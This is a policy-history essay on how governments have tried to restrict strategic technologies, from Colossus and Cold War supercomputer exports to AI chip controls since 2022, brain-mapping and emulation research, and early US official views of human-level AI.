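The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, that only small, defined teams do such work, in close coordination with the agency. In their statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same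 discoveries. Nobody has reported a secrecy order or any other legal compulsion, so the companies' silence about their methods appears as voluntary as IBM's was in 1974.

Government cryptographers may already have known about these weaknesses. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". But the centre is part of GCHQ, which kept its own work on public-key encryption secret for 27 years.

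This secret is unlikely to last as long as differential cryptanalysis did. The NSA has told every foreign agency that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, much as the bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb would work. It had little choice, because it needed thousands of organisations to replace their encryption. American officials also expect criminals and hostile states to get AI with similar abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

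Secrecy about the methods therefore only has to hold until the replacement is finished. Britain and the United States had aimed to finish by the start of 2031. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reports that the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 after the warning. But faster upgrades will not protect messages that foreign agencies have already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

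## Supercomputers and AI chips

Officials can stop a supercomputer at a border much more easily than a copied program, because the machine has to be physically shipped. The United States has relied on this since the 1960s, first against the French nuclear weapons programme and most recently against Chinese AI companies. Britain had already gone further by hiding the existence of its first electronic computers.

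### Colossus

During the Second World War the German high command sent messages in a cipher that the British called Tunny. The cipher machine added a key letter, generated by rotating wheels, to each letter of the message. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, the mathematician Bill Tutte found a faint statistical sign that showed when the starting positions of two wheels had been guessed correctly. The percentages in Copeland's *Colossus* imply that a pattern in the message would match the pattern from the wheels about 54 per cent of the time at the right setting, and about half the time at a wrong one. Counting the matches by hand was impractical because the two wheels had 1,271 possible settings and messages could run to thousands of letters.

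Tommy Flowers, a Post Office telephone engineer, built Colossus, an electronic counting machine for codebreakers. He remembered that they did not really understand his proposal and could hardly believe the result. They first used the machine on a message on 5 February 1944, and it immediately doubled their output. The authorities were not convinced until they had a working computer, but within weeks they were asking for more. They requested four in March, and by April they wanted twelve.

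After the war Churchill ordered the Colossus machines destroyed. GCHQ kept two and shut down the last one in about 1960. Flowers had to listen to praise for ENIAC, an American electronic computer that began operating at the end of 1945, without saying that he had finished his own almost two years earlier. When the computer scientist Brian Randell asked Prime Minister Edward Heath to release more information, Heath refused, according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. The government released photographs in October 1975 but kept the main wartime report secret until 2000.

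The secrecy around Colossus did not keep electronic computing from other countries. The Americans began work on ENIAC in 1943 without knowing about Colossus, and they announced ENIAC soon after the war. Randell's *The Colossus* reports that American codebreakers also developed wartime machines, some with more complex electronics than Colossus.

Britain had a better reason to hide what Colossus was for. Foreign governments might keep trusting cipher machines like Tunny if they did not know that anyone had broken one. Copeland raises the possibility that Britain sold captured Tunny machines abroad and read the traffic. But the Soviet Union, the most important target, already knew part of the secret. John Cairncross, who had given Moscow the MAUD findings in 1941, later worked at Bletchley Park and passed on decrypted Tunny messages.

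Copeland thinks the order to destroy the Colossus machines badly hurt British science and industry. Randell's history suggests that the damage was smaller. Max Newman, who ran the section that used Colossus, moved to the University of Manchester, where in June 1948 engineers completed the first working computer that stored its own program. Two of Flowers's colleagues designed another computer. Alan Turing wanted Flowers himself to build one, but the Post Office laboratory had too much urgent work on the telephone network. The people who knew the secret could use what they had learned, as long as they did not say where they had learned it. Britain lost the credit, but its early computer industry probably suffered more from a shortage of engineers than from the secrecy.

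### A computer for the French bomb

In the 1960s France was building nuclear weapons outside NATO's control. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) ordered American agencies to prevent any help, including equipment sales, that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of those weapons.

The French Atomic Energy Commission, which did both civil and military research, wanted the new CDC 6600, made by the American company Control Data. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was unsure whether the government should interfere. His *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* recommended selling France 63 kilograms of uranium-235, since the United States had agreed to supply it and a refusal would only slightly inconvenience the French. But he wanted more time to judge how much two computer sales would help France's weapons programme.

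Washington refused the export licence in May 1965. According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), it compromised in October 1966, and the civil side of France's Atomic Energy Commission got a CDC 6600 a year later, but the weapons division still could not have one. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of various makes, more than any country except the United States, so the ban applied to one customer in a country that had many similar machines.

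France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968 anyway. Pierre Billaud, who worked on it, writes that French authorities did not support the research until 1966 and that a tip from a foreign source then helped it succeed sooner. If he is right, a faster computer would not have removed the main obstacles.

The French government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry, in 1966. The American refusal helped make the case for it, but ministers were already worried because General Electric had taken control of Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964. The plan concentrated on medium-sized business computers, and Mounier-Kuhn describes its proposal for a large scientific machine as very vague. The embargo therefore helped bring about an expensive programme that did not provide a substitute for the computer the weapons designers had wanted. The government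 had hoped to create an ordinary commercial industry, but *Plan Calcul* (2022) concludes that the state ended up as the industry's financier, entrepreneur and customer.

Ten years later, the French weapons division was still trying to buy an American supercomputer. It had ordered a CDC 7600 in 1975, after Henry Kissinger told the French he would look kindly on a request. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, reported that IBM was furious because officials had consistently told it such sales were forbidden. In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception. Kissinger thought a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not prevent it. By then the CDC 7600 was seven years old, and weapons designers at Los Alamos were getting the first Cray-1, a much faster machine.

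### India builds its own

India wanted a Cray X-MP/24, a supercomputer with two processors. American officials worried that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union, would use it for military research. They also needed Japan's cooperation, because Japanese companies made supercomputers too. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the United States and Japan agreed in November 1986 on rules for how they would compete for the Indian order, and that Washington soon accused the Japanese of breaking them.

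In October 1987 India settled for the $20 million X-MP/14, which had one processor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, 1987). The models differed only in how much computing India could do at once. The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it was under American guard until 1994.

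A second sale failed in December 1992, when India gave up on a $10 million machine that Cray had built for the Indian Institute of Science. American agencies had argued for two years about how to prevent its military use. According to a March 1993 newspaper story reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, the computer was still in the Wisconsin factory, where Cray was using it to test spare parts.

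By then India had spent about $10 million developing its own supercomputer, PARAM. Its engineers connected as many as 256 small computers that anybody could buy. They had a working machine within three years, and by 1993 the newest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. PARAMs sold for about $350,000, and two of the first 14 buyers were research institutes in Russia. India could now use a supercomputer for nuclear research and sell others to countries that the United States would have refused.

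The factor of 28 exaggerates what India gained. A computer made of many small processors is only fast if programmers can divide the work so that the processors rarely wait for one another. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) quotes an engineer who had helped to move a weather program to PARAM and found that it did not give exact results. The head of the PARAM centre replied that it had met the benchmarks. Both men had products to promote, since the engineer had left to work for Cray's new owner. But India's main nuclear laboratory, which had built its own supercomputer, still planned to buy a Cray because many of its programs would not run on the Indian machine without changes.

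Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had succeeded because India had to build its own machine. This did delay India, but the United States could not restrict how India used its PARAM computers, as it could with a machine it sold. In 1992 the conditions of sale for the weather centre's Cray had led the centre to turn away Indian engineers who wanted to use it for fighter aircraft and missile calculations.

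### Why the threshold had to rise

Export rules need a numerical threshold to separate supercomputers from ordinary computers. Kissinger's 1971 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set one for France. The United States would require special assurances only for computers whose bus, the channel carrying data between their parts, could move more than 200 million bits per second.

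Fifteen years later, in September 1986, Compaq began selling a desktop computer with Intel's new 386 processor. The processor ran at 16 million clock cycles per second and could transfer 32 bits every two cycles, so its maximum transfer rate was 256 million bits per second. If officials had never changed the threshold, they would have had to treat an office computer as a possible aid to nuclear weapons design.

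In the 1990s the United States measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996 exporters needed a licence to sell a machine rated above 2,000 to military users in about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. In August 1999 Apple introduced a desktop computer that exceeded this limit and advertised it with pictures of tanks. President Clinton had already announced a higher limit, but Congress had given itself six months to review any change. By early 2002 the limit had risen 95-fold to 190,000, doubling about every eleven months.

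Raising the limit saved officials from reviewing thousands of harmless sales, but it meant that the controls could still preserve a lead over a rival without keeping any fixed capability from anyone for long. The calculations for a particular bomb do not get harder with time, so a computer that was useful to French weapons designers in 1965 would have been just as useful to another country's designers in 1995, when anyone could buy a better one in a shop.

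### China's supercomputers

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on a list of organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. The university had designed Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Intel processors. Officials said they believed the centres' machines had supported work on nuclear explosives.

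In June 2016, 16 months later, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight. It used processors designed in China and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers had already been working on those processors for years when the listing gave the government a stronger reason to fund the work. In April 2021 the Commerce Department listed another seven organisations, including four supercomputing centres and companies that designed Chinese processors.

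That year specialists began reporting that China had built two exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to submit their results, and the Chinese owners did not submit theirs. The American computer Frontier therefore took first place in May 2022 as the first exascale machine on the list.

This secrecy was loose, and China evidently did not mind specialists knowing about the machines. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum computer on one of them, and its paper described the machine's performance. The usual explanation for the secrecy is that China wanted to avoid attracting more American restrictions. The record supports this, since officials had been able to see from a high place in the ranking which centres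 and suppliers to look at. Like Britain with Colossus, China gave up public credit, but it kept using the computers.

### Chip controls since 2022

The United States had previously targeted a few Chinese supercomputing centres, but on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it restricted exports of AI-training chips to all of China. It also restricted the tools that make advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping the most advanced Chinese chip factories. Officials said they were worried about weapons, military planning and surveillance, which does not show that they expected human-level AI.

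The rules score a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced that speed to 400 and sold China slightly altered versions, the A800 and H800, with their processing power intact. A year later the Commerce Department removed the condition, and Nvidia designed the H20. It is much weaker at calculation but has fast memory, so it runs already-trained models well.

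| Date | American rule | What Nvidia could sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on both processing and connection speed | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Limits on processing alone | H20, with a score of about 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | No H20s until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case decisions on the H200 | H200, with a score of about 15,800, if licensed |

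The last two changes depended more on politics than on chip performance. The National Law Review notes that the Commerce Department stopped H20 sales with a private letter and issued no public document when it allowed them again. The department's January 2026 rule made it possible to sell a chip that scored more than three times the 2022 rule's limit. Sellers had to meet nine conditions, including a cap tied to their American sales.

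In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and required licences almost everywhere, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. The rule also covered the weights of some AI models. Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) reports that the government formally withdrew most of it only on 19 November 2026, when a replacement came into force.

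Exporters currently need a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also need one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on, but it exempted American-owned customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

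The biggest change concerns renting chips. Previously, a Chinese company did not need to import chips if it could use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know that it will give Chinese companies access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large order among connected buildings, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

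The limit is low enough to matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined score of about 32 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule (BIS (2026)).

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have behaved as if they were short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the chip embargo was. Buyers also evaded the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Buyers would not take the risks of smuggling if they could easily get equally good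 chips at home.

But smugglers still got many chips through. Chips are small and valuable, and a dealer in Singapore or Malaysia could resell them with false papers. The estimate of how many were smuggled is very uncertain, because nobody can count successful smugglers. Even its middle figure would be enough for dozens of clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek V3.

DeepSeek V3 does not clearly support either side of the debate over export controls. The company used H800 chips, which had been legal to export until October 2023, so the model shows a flaw in the first rule rather than the failure of a complete ban. Its engineers also reorganised the training to cope with the H800's slower connections. The controls gave them a reason to do this, but the method would also have been useful to anyone trying to save money.

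China's own production grew, but not enough to replace imports quickly. In June 2025 the American official in charge of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. Some of Huawei's supply also came from abroad. In 2024 researchers took apart one of its AI processors and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had apparently thought it was working for a different customer. The November 2026 rule makes chip factories check more carefully who designed the chips they make.

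The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. They seem to have preferred some delay to continued dependence on a supplier that the United States could cut off, much as India did when it built the PARAM supercomputer.

The best Chinese models in 2026 were only months behind the best American ones. We can't infer from this how large the gap would have been if China had had unlimited chips, and the rules kept changing before anyone could test a strict version. The controls probably had more effect on how much computing Chinese companies could do than on whether they could train a good model at all. A company with a few thousand smuggled or rented chips can train one strong model, but it has less computing left for experiments and for serving customers. That shortage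 would become more serious if AI systems did most of the research, because a laboratory with ten times the chips could then run about ten times as many AI researchers.

### Why chip factories are harder to copy

The builders of PARAM could buy processors on the open market and only had to connect them, and China's supercomputer builders could design their own. Neither approach helps a country that cannot manufacture advanced chips, because chipmaking machines are much harder to get than the chips.

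A chip factory prints circuits on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous generation used 193. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. It depends on a German company for mirrors and an American subsidiary for the light source, which fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each machine costs well over $100 million and needs regular service from ASML's engineers. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019.

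Stealing the plans for a chip factory would not be enough, just as the Soviet Union still had to wait for plutonium after stealing plans for the bomb. The Soviet Union also needed only a few bombs to be safe from an American monopoly, whereas a country that takes ten years to copy today's chip factory will have ten-year-old technology when its rivals have something newer.

But a determined country can sometimes get round a chokepoint with poorer inputs, as the Soviets did with low-grade uranium ore. By 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making fairly advanced phone chips for Huawei with chip-printing machines that use an older type of light. It prints fine patterns in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer of the finished chips work. A government willing to pay for the waste can get round the control this way,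 but it is expensive and becomes harder with each new generation of chips.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government hoped for working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. If they are right, the restriction on these machines will have held for about a decade, compared with three years for India's first supercomputer and 16 months for TaihuLight. It has lasted this long only because the Dutch government agreed to it, and ASML loses sales every year it continues.

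## Brain emulation and brain mapping

No government is known to have restricted brain emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now generally expect to emulate a human brain one day, but probably not for a few decades. Several governments already fund research that emulation would depend on, and the United States has considered controls on a related technology.

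Scanning, interpretation of the scans and computing have all advanced since Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for emulation in 2008, but scanning and interpretation are much further behind than computing.

### Scanning

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice. People then check the tracing, because the software sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together. The finished map of which neurons connect to which is called a *connectome*.

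The first connectome, of a worm with 300 neurons, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024 and took 33 person-years of checking. The figures below come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | All |
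| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, partly checked | 0.2 per cent |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, partly checked | 0.00007 per cent |

The human sample came from epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only 104 that people had checked.

Checking the map is the main expense of mapping a brain. Checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a mouse neuron can take 40 hours because it is much larger and has more branches. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the map another $7–21 billion. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that newer methods could reduce the total to about $100 million. Google has released software that needs about 80 times less human checking.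 Researchers can also soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its size, which makes the connections visible under a cheaper light microscope. E11 Bio, a nonprofit laboratory, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make neurons easier to tell apart.

Schons's estimate depends on these methods working on a whole brain. E11 Bio has demonstrated its labels on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/50,000 of a mouse brain.

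For a human brain, Schons multiplies by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first map, roughly three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. But he expects the first human emulation, in the late 2040s, to cost only tens of billions, so he must expect equipment to get cheaper. He acknowledges that emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

### Interpreting the scan

A connectome shows where neurons touch, but electron microscopes reveal little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Researchers can learn the strength of these effects by recording living neurons. They have never recorded more than about half of a worm's neurons at once, and the most they have recorded in a mouse is about a million out of 70 million, measured only twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will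 never be possible.

Researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch, and the map leaves these signals out. Forty years after the first worm connectome, there is still no convincing worm emulation.

Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of its brain in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. The number of connections between two neurons sets the strength of the signal, and the chemical that the sending neuron uses determines whether the signal excites or inhibits. The team had to adjust only one number, the overall strength of a connection. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were correct.

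Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, though. The model cannot learn, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, whereas a real brain is always active. Researchers hope to work out in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behaviour, and then apply those rules to scans of human brains. Nobody knows whether this will work for memory or language.

### Computing power and the order of research

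Computers are already close to the size needed to emulate a human brain. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, at about a hundredth of the speed of a real brain. The group had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation tested the computers but did not emulate any particular person's brain. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 modern processors, and several AI companies own more than that.

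Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the danger depends on the order in which researchers solve these problems. If computing power is the last obstacle, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and their numbers will grow only as computers improve. If scanning or interpretation is the last obstacle, computers will already be cheap when emulation first works, the case Hanson conceded would be dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner. More tentatively, they preferred scanning to be ready before researchers fully understood the brain, because there would be more emulations from the start.

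Hanson expected computing to still be expensive when emulation arrived. He would be right if it arrived today, since the hardware for one emulated person would cost $600 million at about $30,000 a processor. But if processors become a hundred times cheaper by the time the scans are ready, the same money would buy hardware for a hundred people. Scanning and interpretation are lagging behind computing, which is the order of development that Eckersley and Sandberg considered more dangerous.

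If they are right, a government that restricted brain scanning out of caution could make things worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. They were also wary of secrecy. They thought open research would be safer as long as owners could keep their computers secure, but might be more dangerous if thieves could easily take over other people's machines.

### What a government could see

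In the passage that Carrigan quotes, Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, and sometimes only pen and paper. He contrasted this with emulation, which needed heavy equipment.

A project to scan a whole human brain with electron microscopes would be very hard to hide. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning one brain within ten years would take about 30,000 microscopes, and the buildings would be the size of semiconductor plants. Few companies make such microscopes, so an intelligence agency could find out who was buying them.

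Light microscopes would be less conspicuous. One fast model costs $175,000 to $250,000 and has photographed a whole mouse brain in a day, though not finely enough to trace every neuron. If researchers can make it sharp enough to do that, a brain-mapping project could build its scanners from lenses and lasers that thousands of laboratories buy.

Storage purchases are not a reliable sign of a brain-mapping project either. The raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 100 million hard drives of 20 terabytes each. But the best compression shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128, so about a million drives could be enough. A large cloud company could buy that many for its ordinary business.

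The researchers would be easier to watch. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. An agency could keep a list of all of them. If a secret project hired many of them, others could infer its existence from the missing papers, as Flerov did when fission papers disappeared from the journals he checked in 1942.

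So Bostrom was right that a state could detect a human-scale project, at least with today's methods. But the state might not understand what it had found. The operators of a brain-mapping plant could hide its purpose, as Oak Ridge's did, and they would have a credible medical purpose to give instead. A mouse project would attract even less notice, since the 20 electron microscopes in the Wellcome Trust's plan would fit in an ordinary research institute.

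A finished emulation would also be far easier to hide than the plant that produced it. Schons estimates that a running human model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, which is 50 to 150 hard drives. A thief could carry them away in a van. A state might therefore notice the project years in advance and still fail to keep the result to itself.

The AI half of Bostrom's comparison is out of date. Training a frontier model now takes a data centre visible from the road, so emulation is no longer clearly easier to monitor than AI.

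### What governments pay for

A LessWrong participant had trusted IARPA, the intelligence research agency, to notice such a technology. By 2016 the agency was funding the largest brain-mapping project of its time, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), and hoped to improve machine learning by copying methods from the brain. The project mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in the table above. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse over six days, then mapped the same tissue so that they could compare the neurons' activity with their connections.

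Civilian agencies have funded brain mapping mostly for medicine and basic science. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a five-year, $150 million programme to develop methods for mapping whole mammalian brains. Its most prominent project, a $33 million effort led by Harvard to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, apparently lost the agency's support when priorities changed in early 2025, though the work continued. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) describes deep anxiety among neuroscientists about American funding cuts that year. If officials had thought that a mouse connectome was a step towards a decisive technology, they would probably have protected a project that cost so little.

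The European Union came closer to paying for emulation. In 2013 it launched the Human Brain Project, a ten-year project with about €1 billion in funding that adopted some goals of an earlier Swiss attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. Several of the Swiss project's goals proved harder to reach than expected, according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025).

China approved a 15-year brain project in March 2016. Two months later, President Xi Jinping said that brain mapping would help guide "the development of intelligent technology", as quoted by Hannas and Chang (2021) in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*. They counted 30 Chinese institutes that worked mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or connections between brains and computers. In a survey they cite, 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists thought that brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI.

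Hannas and Chang, who work at a Georgetown University research centre, shared Shulman and Armstrong's worry that an early lead in AI could grow until nobody could catch up. They also thought the United States was bad at tracking foreign technology. Their article appeared in a journal of the US National Defense University, so by 2021 the strategic argument had reached a publication that American officers read. The article is about AI that borrows from the brain, though, and does not discuss copying a particular person's brain.

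That distinction matters less if brain maps help AI designers long before anyone completes an emulation. A state could then get much of the military benefit without taking emulation seriously. There is little sign of this so far, since the leading Chinese models of 2026, like the American ones, were trained mainly on text.

### American restrictions since 2018

A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain and turns them into commands, for instance to let a paralysed person move a cursor. In November 2018 the US Commerce Department put these devices on a list of technologies that might need export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021) asked whether the devices could give the United States or an adversary "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". The document discusses prosthetics,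 entertainment and soldiers who make better decisions or work with unmanned vehicles, but none of its twelve numbered questions concerns emulation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received only 18 comments on export controls for brain-computer interfaces, and most of them opposed controls because the devices help paralysed patients. Carmakers also objected, since they hoped to use brain signals to help drivers with slow reactions avoid crashes (Export Compliance Daily, *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears*, 2022). To learn more, the bureau held a two-day conference in February 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce*, 2023). Companies there warned above all against requiring licences for foreign researchers in American laboratories. Matt Angle, who runs the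 implant company Paradromics, said, "People not born in the U.S. built this industry" (Export Compliance Daily, *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls*, 2023).

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reported that the bureau sent the White House a rule on "Critical Technologies Controls" in June 2026. The government's public agenda described it only as a rule on emerging and foundational technologies. Later that summer, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* (2026) still described the controls on brain-computer interfaces as proposed, nearly eight years after officials first listed the technology.

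The government acted much faster against a particular buyer. In December 2021 it added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes to the trade list it had used against Chinese supercomputing centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) cites their use of biotechnology for the Chinese military, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but gives no details of any such weapon. Exporters need a licence to supply them with any product covered by American export rules, and officials will normally refuse one.

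Equipment got past the export restriction almost at once. Between February 2022 and August 2023, Plexon, a small company in Dallas, exported eight systems for recording neurons to a listed organisation, according to MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026). Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* identifies the buyer as the academy. Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty in August 2026, but it will not have to pay if it completes an audit and breaks no more export rules for five years.

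Plexon's machines record individual neurons in living animals, and emulation researchers need such recordings to interpret their scans. The listing could therefore unintentionally slow emulation work at the academy, but other Chinese institutes could still buy the same equipment. Controls on brain-computer interfaces would apply to electrodes and the software that reads them, but an emulation project would spend most of its money on microscopes for imaging dead tissue.

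## How governments judged human-level AI before 2026

Officials have written very little about brain emulation, but since 2016 they have written a good deal about human-level AI, which they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). American officials considered the idea in 2016 and put it aside. They took it more seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, around the time most AI researchers began predicting that AGI would arrive sooner.

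### The White House in 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops on AI and invited written comments. It published its conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that human-level AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, two of Obama's advisers called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

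The forecast now looks badly overconfident, because halfway through those 20 years a general-purpose AI model found the flaw in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed.

The council knew the argument, since it described how an intelligence explosion might happen. The subcommittee that wrote the document included the CIA, the NSA and the office that oversees IARPA, the agencies that a LessWrong participant had trusted to notice. Obama had heard the argument too. In an interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, he mentioned talking to people like the businessman Elon Musk, who worried about superintelligent machines. Obama thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off, and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers.

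The council argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It recommended dealing with existing security, privacy and safety problems and funding some longer-term research. This is partly right, because secure computers are useful either way. But an official who expected human-level AI within fifteen years would also have wanted to know who was training the largest models, whether thieves could copy them, and who could buy the chips. By the end of 2023 the government had started asking the first two questions and restricting chip sales.

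The council's best advice was to watch for milestones. It asked officials to track progress at home and abroad, and asked companies to warn the government if a milestone was near. Researchers had suggested three kinds:

- One system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, as a robot would if it could do all the routine cleaning in a house.
- One method replaces several that researchers had needed for different problems.
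- A model applies what it has learned to new tasks. For example, learning to translate English into Spanish might help it learn to write Russian poetry.

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word of a text. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, or none. No robot could clean a house, but GPT-3 went a long way towards the other two milestones. American policy did not visibly change afterwards.

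The council also warned that competition might make companies secretive and progress harder to follow. It was proved right in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 but would not reveal the model's size or how much computing it had used.

### What scientists told the government

Officials were mostly repeating what scientists had told them. The main American society of AI researchers wrote to the White House that most researchers in the field were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Another professional group thought such AI was decades away and might never arrive. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for research on giving AI the right values, but he described this work as important "over the very long term".

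One commenter, Manuel Beltran of the defence contractor Boeing, warned that brain emulation would let the smartest, richest and most powerful people multiply their influence. The council did not mention emulation in its passage on long-term risks.

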